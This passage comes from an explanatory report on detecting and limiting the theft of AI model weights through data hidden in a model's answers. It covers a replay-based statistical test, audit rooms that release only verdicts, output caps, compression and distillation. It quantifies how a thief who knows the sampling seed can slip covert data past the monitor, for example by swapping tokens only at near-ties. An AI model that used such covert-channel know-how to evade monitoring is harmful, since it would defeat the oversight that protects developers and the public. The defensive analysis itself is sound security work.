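where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch across a wide enough gap and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers do, and *λ* is the stake, which the test sets using only earlier answers.

For example, let *q* be 0.2 and *λ* be 2.5. A mismatch triples the score, and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a thief raises the mismatch rate to 60 per cent, the score will typically pass 200 after about 14 answers.

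A theorem by Jean Ville guarantees that an honest server's score has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching 200, however long the test runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues average seven such scores, each with a different minimum gap, and raise the alarm when the average reaches 200. They allow another 0.5 per cent for the chance that they misjudged the honest rates, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent over the system's life.

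The test was tried on two kinds of thief. One can't see the seed, so it often substitutes a token that scores well below the top choice. The other knows the seed and changes a token only when the top two are almost tied.

| Model | Thief without the seed: typical number of answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: fastest leak tested, in bits per token | Thief with the seed: runs caught within 250 answers |
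|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test detected the thief who lacked the seed in every run and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied the 2025 labels and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. That rule missed every thief who lacked the seed and raised false alarms in at least 98 per cent of honest runs. The comparison is a little unfair to the older scheme, because its designers deliberately left open how to combine the labels into an alarm. But it shows that a low error rate per token is not enough for continuous monitoring.

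The thief who knows the seed is still a serious problem. At 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fully busy service with 200,000 chips would leak 1 TB in about eight days. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 30 of that model's answers to leak. Even the thief without the seed could send an estimated 130 to 740 bits before the typical alarm, so a key might leak before anyone reacted. Keys therefore need to stay off the server that runs the model.

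The guarantee against false alarms also depends on the defender calibrating the test while the server is known to be clean, and recalibrating it when the software or the mix of questions changes. All 1,000 runs for each setting reshuffled the same 250 answers, so they provide little evidence of how the test would behave on another service.

### A foreign evaluator's questions

A foreign evaluator who questions a model in the prover's data centre receives every answer without needing fake accounts. If the evaluator's government had also compromised the server, it could use all of those answers to steal the model. The prover can replay the answers on its own machines without the evaluator's help.

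The table shows how long a 2 TB model would take to leak. The times in the middle column are based on the physical maximum of 17 bits per token, which no readable answer could reach, and those in the last column are based on 0.1 bits per token.

| Daily output | No check on the answers | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 answers of 500 tokens | About 500 years | Over 80,000 years |
| 10 billion tokens from AI agents under test | 94 days | 44 years |
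| 200,000 busy chips serving the public | 39 minutes | 4.6 days |

An inspector with a fixed list of questions therefore poses little threat to the full weights, even without replay. Tests that run many AI agents around the clock could leak the full weights in months without replay, but would take decades with it. Compression would shorten all these times. If the thief could compress the model by a factor of 14, 44 years would become about three.

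### A room that releases only verdicts

The sealed audit room in Cankaya's design can leak far less. A rigged computer inside it can leak only about one bit per audit, by either blocking the verdict or letting it through.

At 1,000 audits a day, a 2 TB model would take about 44 million years to leak this way, but a 256-bit key could leak within a day. Limiting the number of faults slows the leak considerably. If the room shuts down for investigation after three faults in 1,000 audits, a rigged computer can produce about 167 million different patterns of faults, enough to convey only 27 bits. Leaking the key would then take about ten days, and the parties would have investigated the room many times before the whole key got out.

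The parties should also release verdicts at fixed times, because a delay could be a signal too. For traffic leaving the data centre, Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding fake failures that outsiders can't distinguish from real ones. Adding fake failures in the audit room could likewise mask a rigged computer's signals, but some audits would have to be repeated.

### A plain cap on outgoing data

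A cap on outgoing data works without seeds, replay or assumptions about how a thief hides the file. If only 20 megabytes can leave each day, removing 2 TB of weights would take at least 274 years. The daily 20 megabytes is still enough for the 10,000 answers in the table, at about 4 bytes per token, so a cap alone would protect the full weights during an ordinary inspection.

An output cap works less well for heavy testing. Ten billion tokens fill about 40 GB, and a thief who used all of that could take the model in 50 days. Compressing the answers would allow a tighter cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used language models to shrink answers to about 7 per cent of their size without changing a word in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Asking the model for a shorter version first reduced this to about 3 per cent. With caps to match, the theft would take about two years at 7 per cent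 and four and a half years at 3 per cent. But a shorter version may leave out what an evaluator wants to see, such as a missing step in dangerous instructions.

For the same traffic, replay gives a much lower limit on leakage than a cap on outgoing data does, but it depends on more assumptions. A site could use both, so that a thief who defeated the replay would still be limited by the cap. A cap would not help with a public chatbot, because it sends out too much legitimate traffic.

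Cankaya and colleagues propose another safeguard for busy servers. The server would send about 50 candidate tokens to a separate device, which would add a little noise and choose one. The noise would hide the small rounding differences that a thief relies on. They have not built this safeguard, but estimate that it would slow the generation of each token by less than 0.02 per cent.

### What the measurements leave out

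The largest model in the replay tests has 32 billion weights, while a frontier model may have a trillion or more. Size may matter less than noise, meaning the mismatched tokens that appear even in honest answers. Like many frontier models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B use only some of their weights for each token. Their honest answers contained about three to four times as many mismatched tokens as those of the other two models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute the difference to this design.

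Busy commercial servers may also be noisier than the ones in the tests. In experiments for the 2025 scheme, OpenAI's 4o-mini answered one question 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers diverged at about 5 per cent of points in the text, compared with 0.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on a quiet local server. More noise makes it easier for a thief to hide data in the answers. Thieves could also look for questions that produce unusually many near-ties, but nobody has yet measured how much that would help.

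The replay experiments cover only text. Images, speech and video carry far more data, and the first table shows how much faster a model could leak through them. No check on answers can prevent leaks through backups, developers' accounts or drives in people's pockets.

The security game also counts a theft only if the receiver recovers every bit, but a damaged copy might still be valuable. The compression experiments show that retraining can repair much damage. Brown and colleagues tried to make models harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent. They had more success with a watermark that records where and when a copy was used. It takes a tenth of a second to add and survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

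A thief may not need hidden data, because they can train their own model to imitate another using its answers as examples, a method called distillation. Replay would not detect this, since the answers are genuine. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations have typically performed much worse than the original, and leave them out of their estimates. But an evaluator who collected 10 billion tokens a day for 30 days would have 300 billion tokens of training material. The prover could limit the number and range of questions, or withhold the model's probabilities for each token, though either would make the evaluation less informative.

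Verdicts are much less useful to an imitator. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small model, ask the stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about problems Haiku had got wrong. Haiku then solved 23 per cent of the school mathematics problems that it had missed but a stronger model could solve. It solved 19 per cent when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from further reasoning rather than from Opus's ten one-bit answers.
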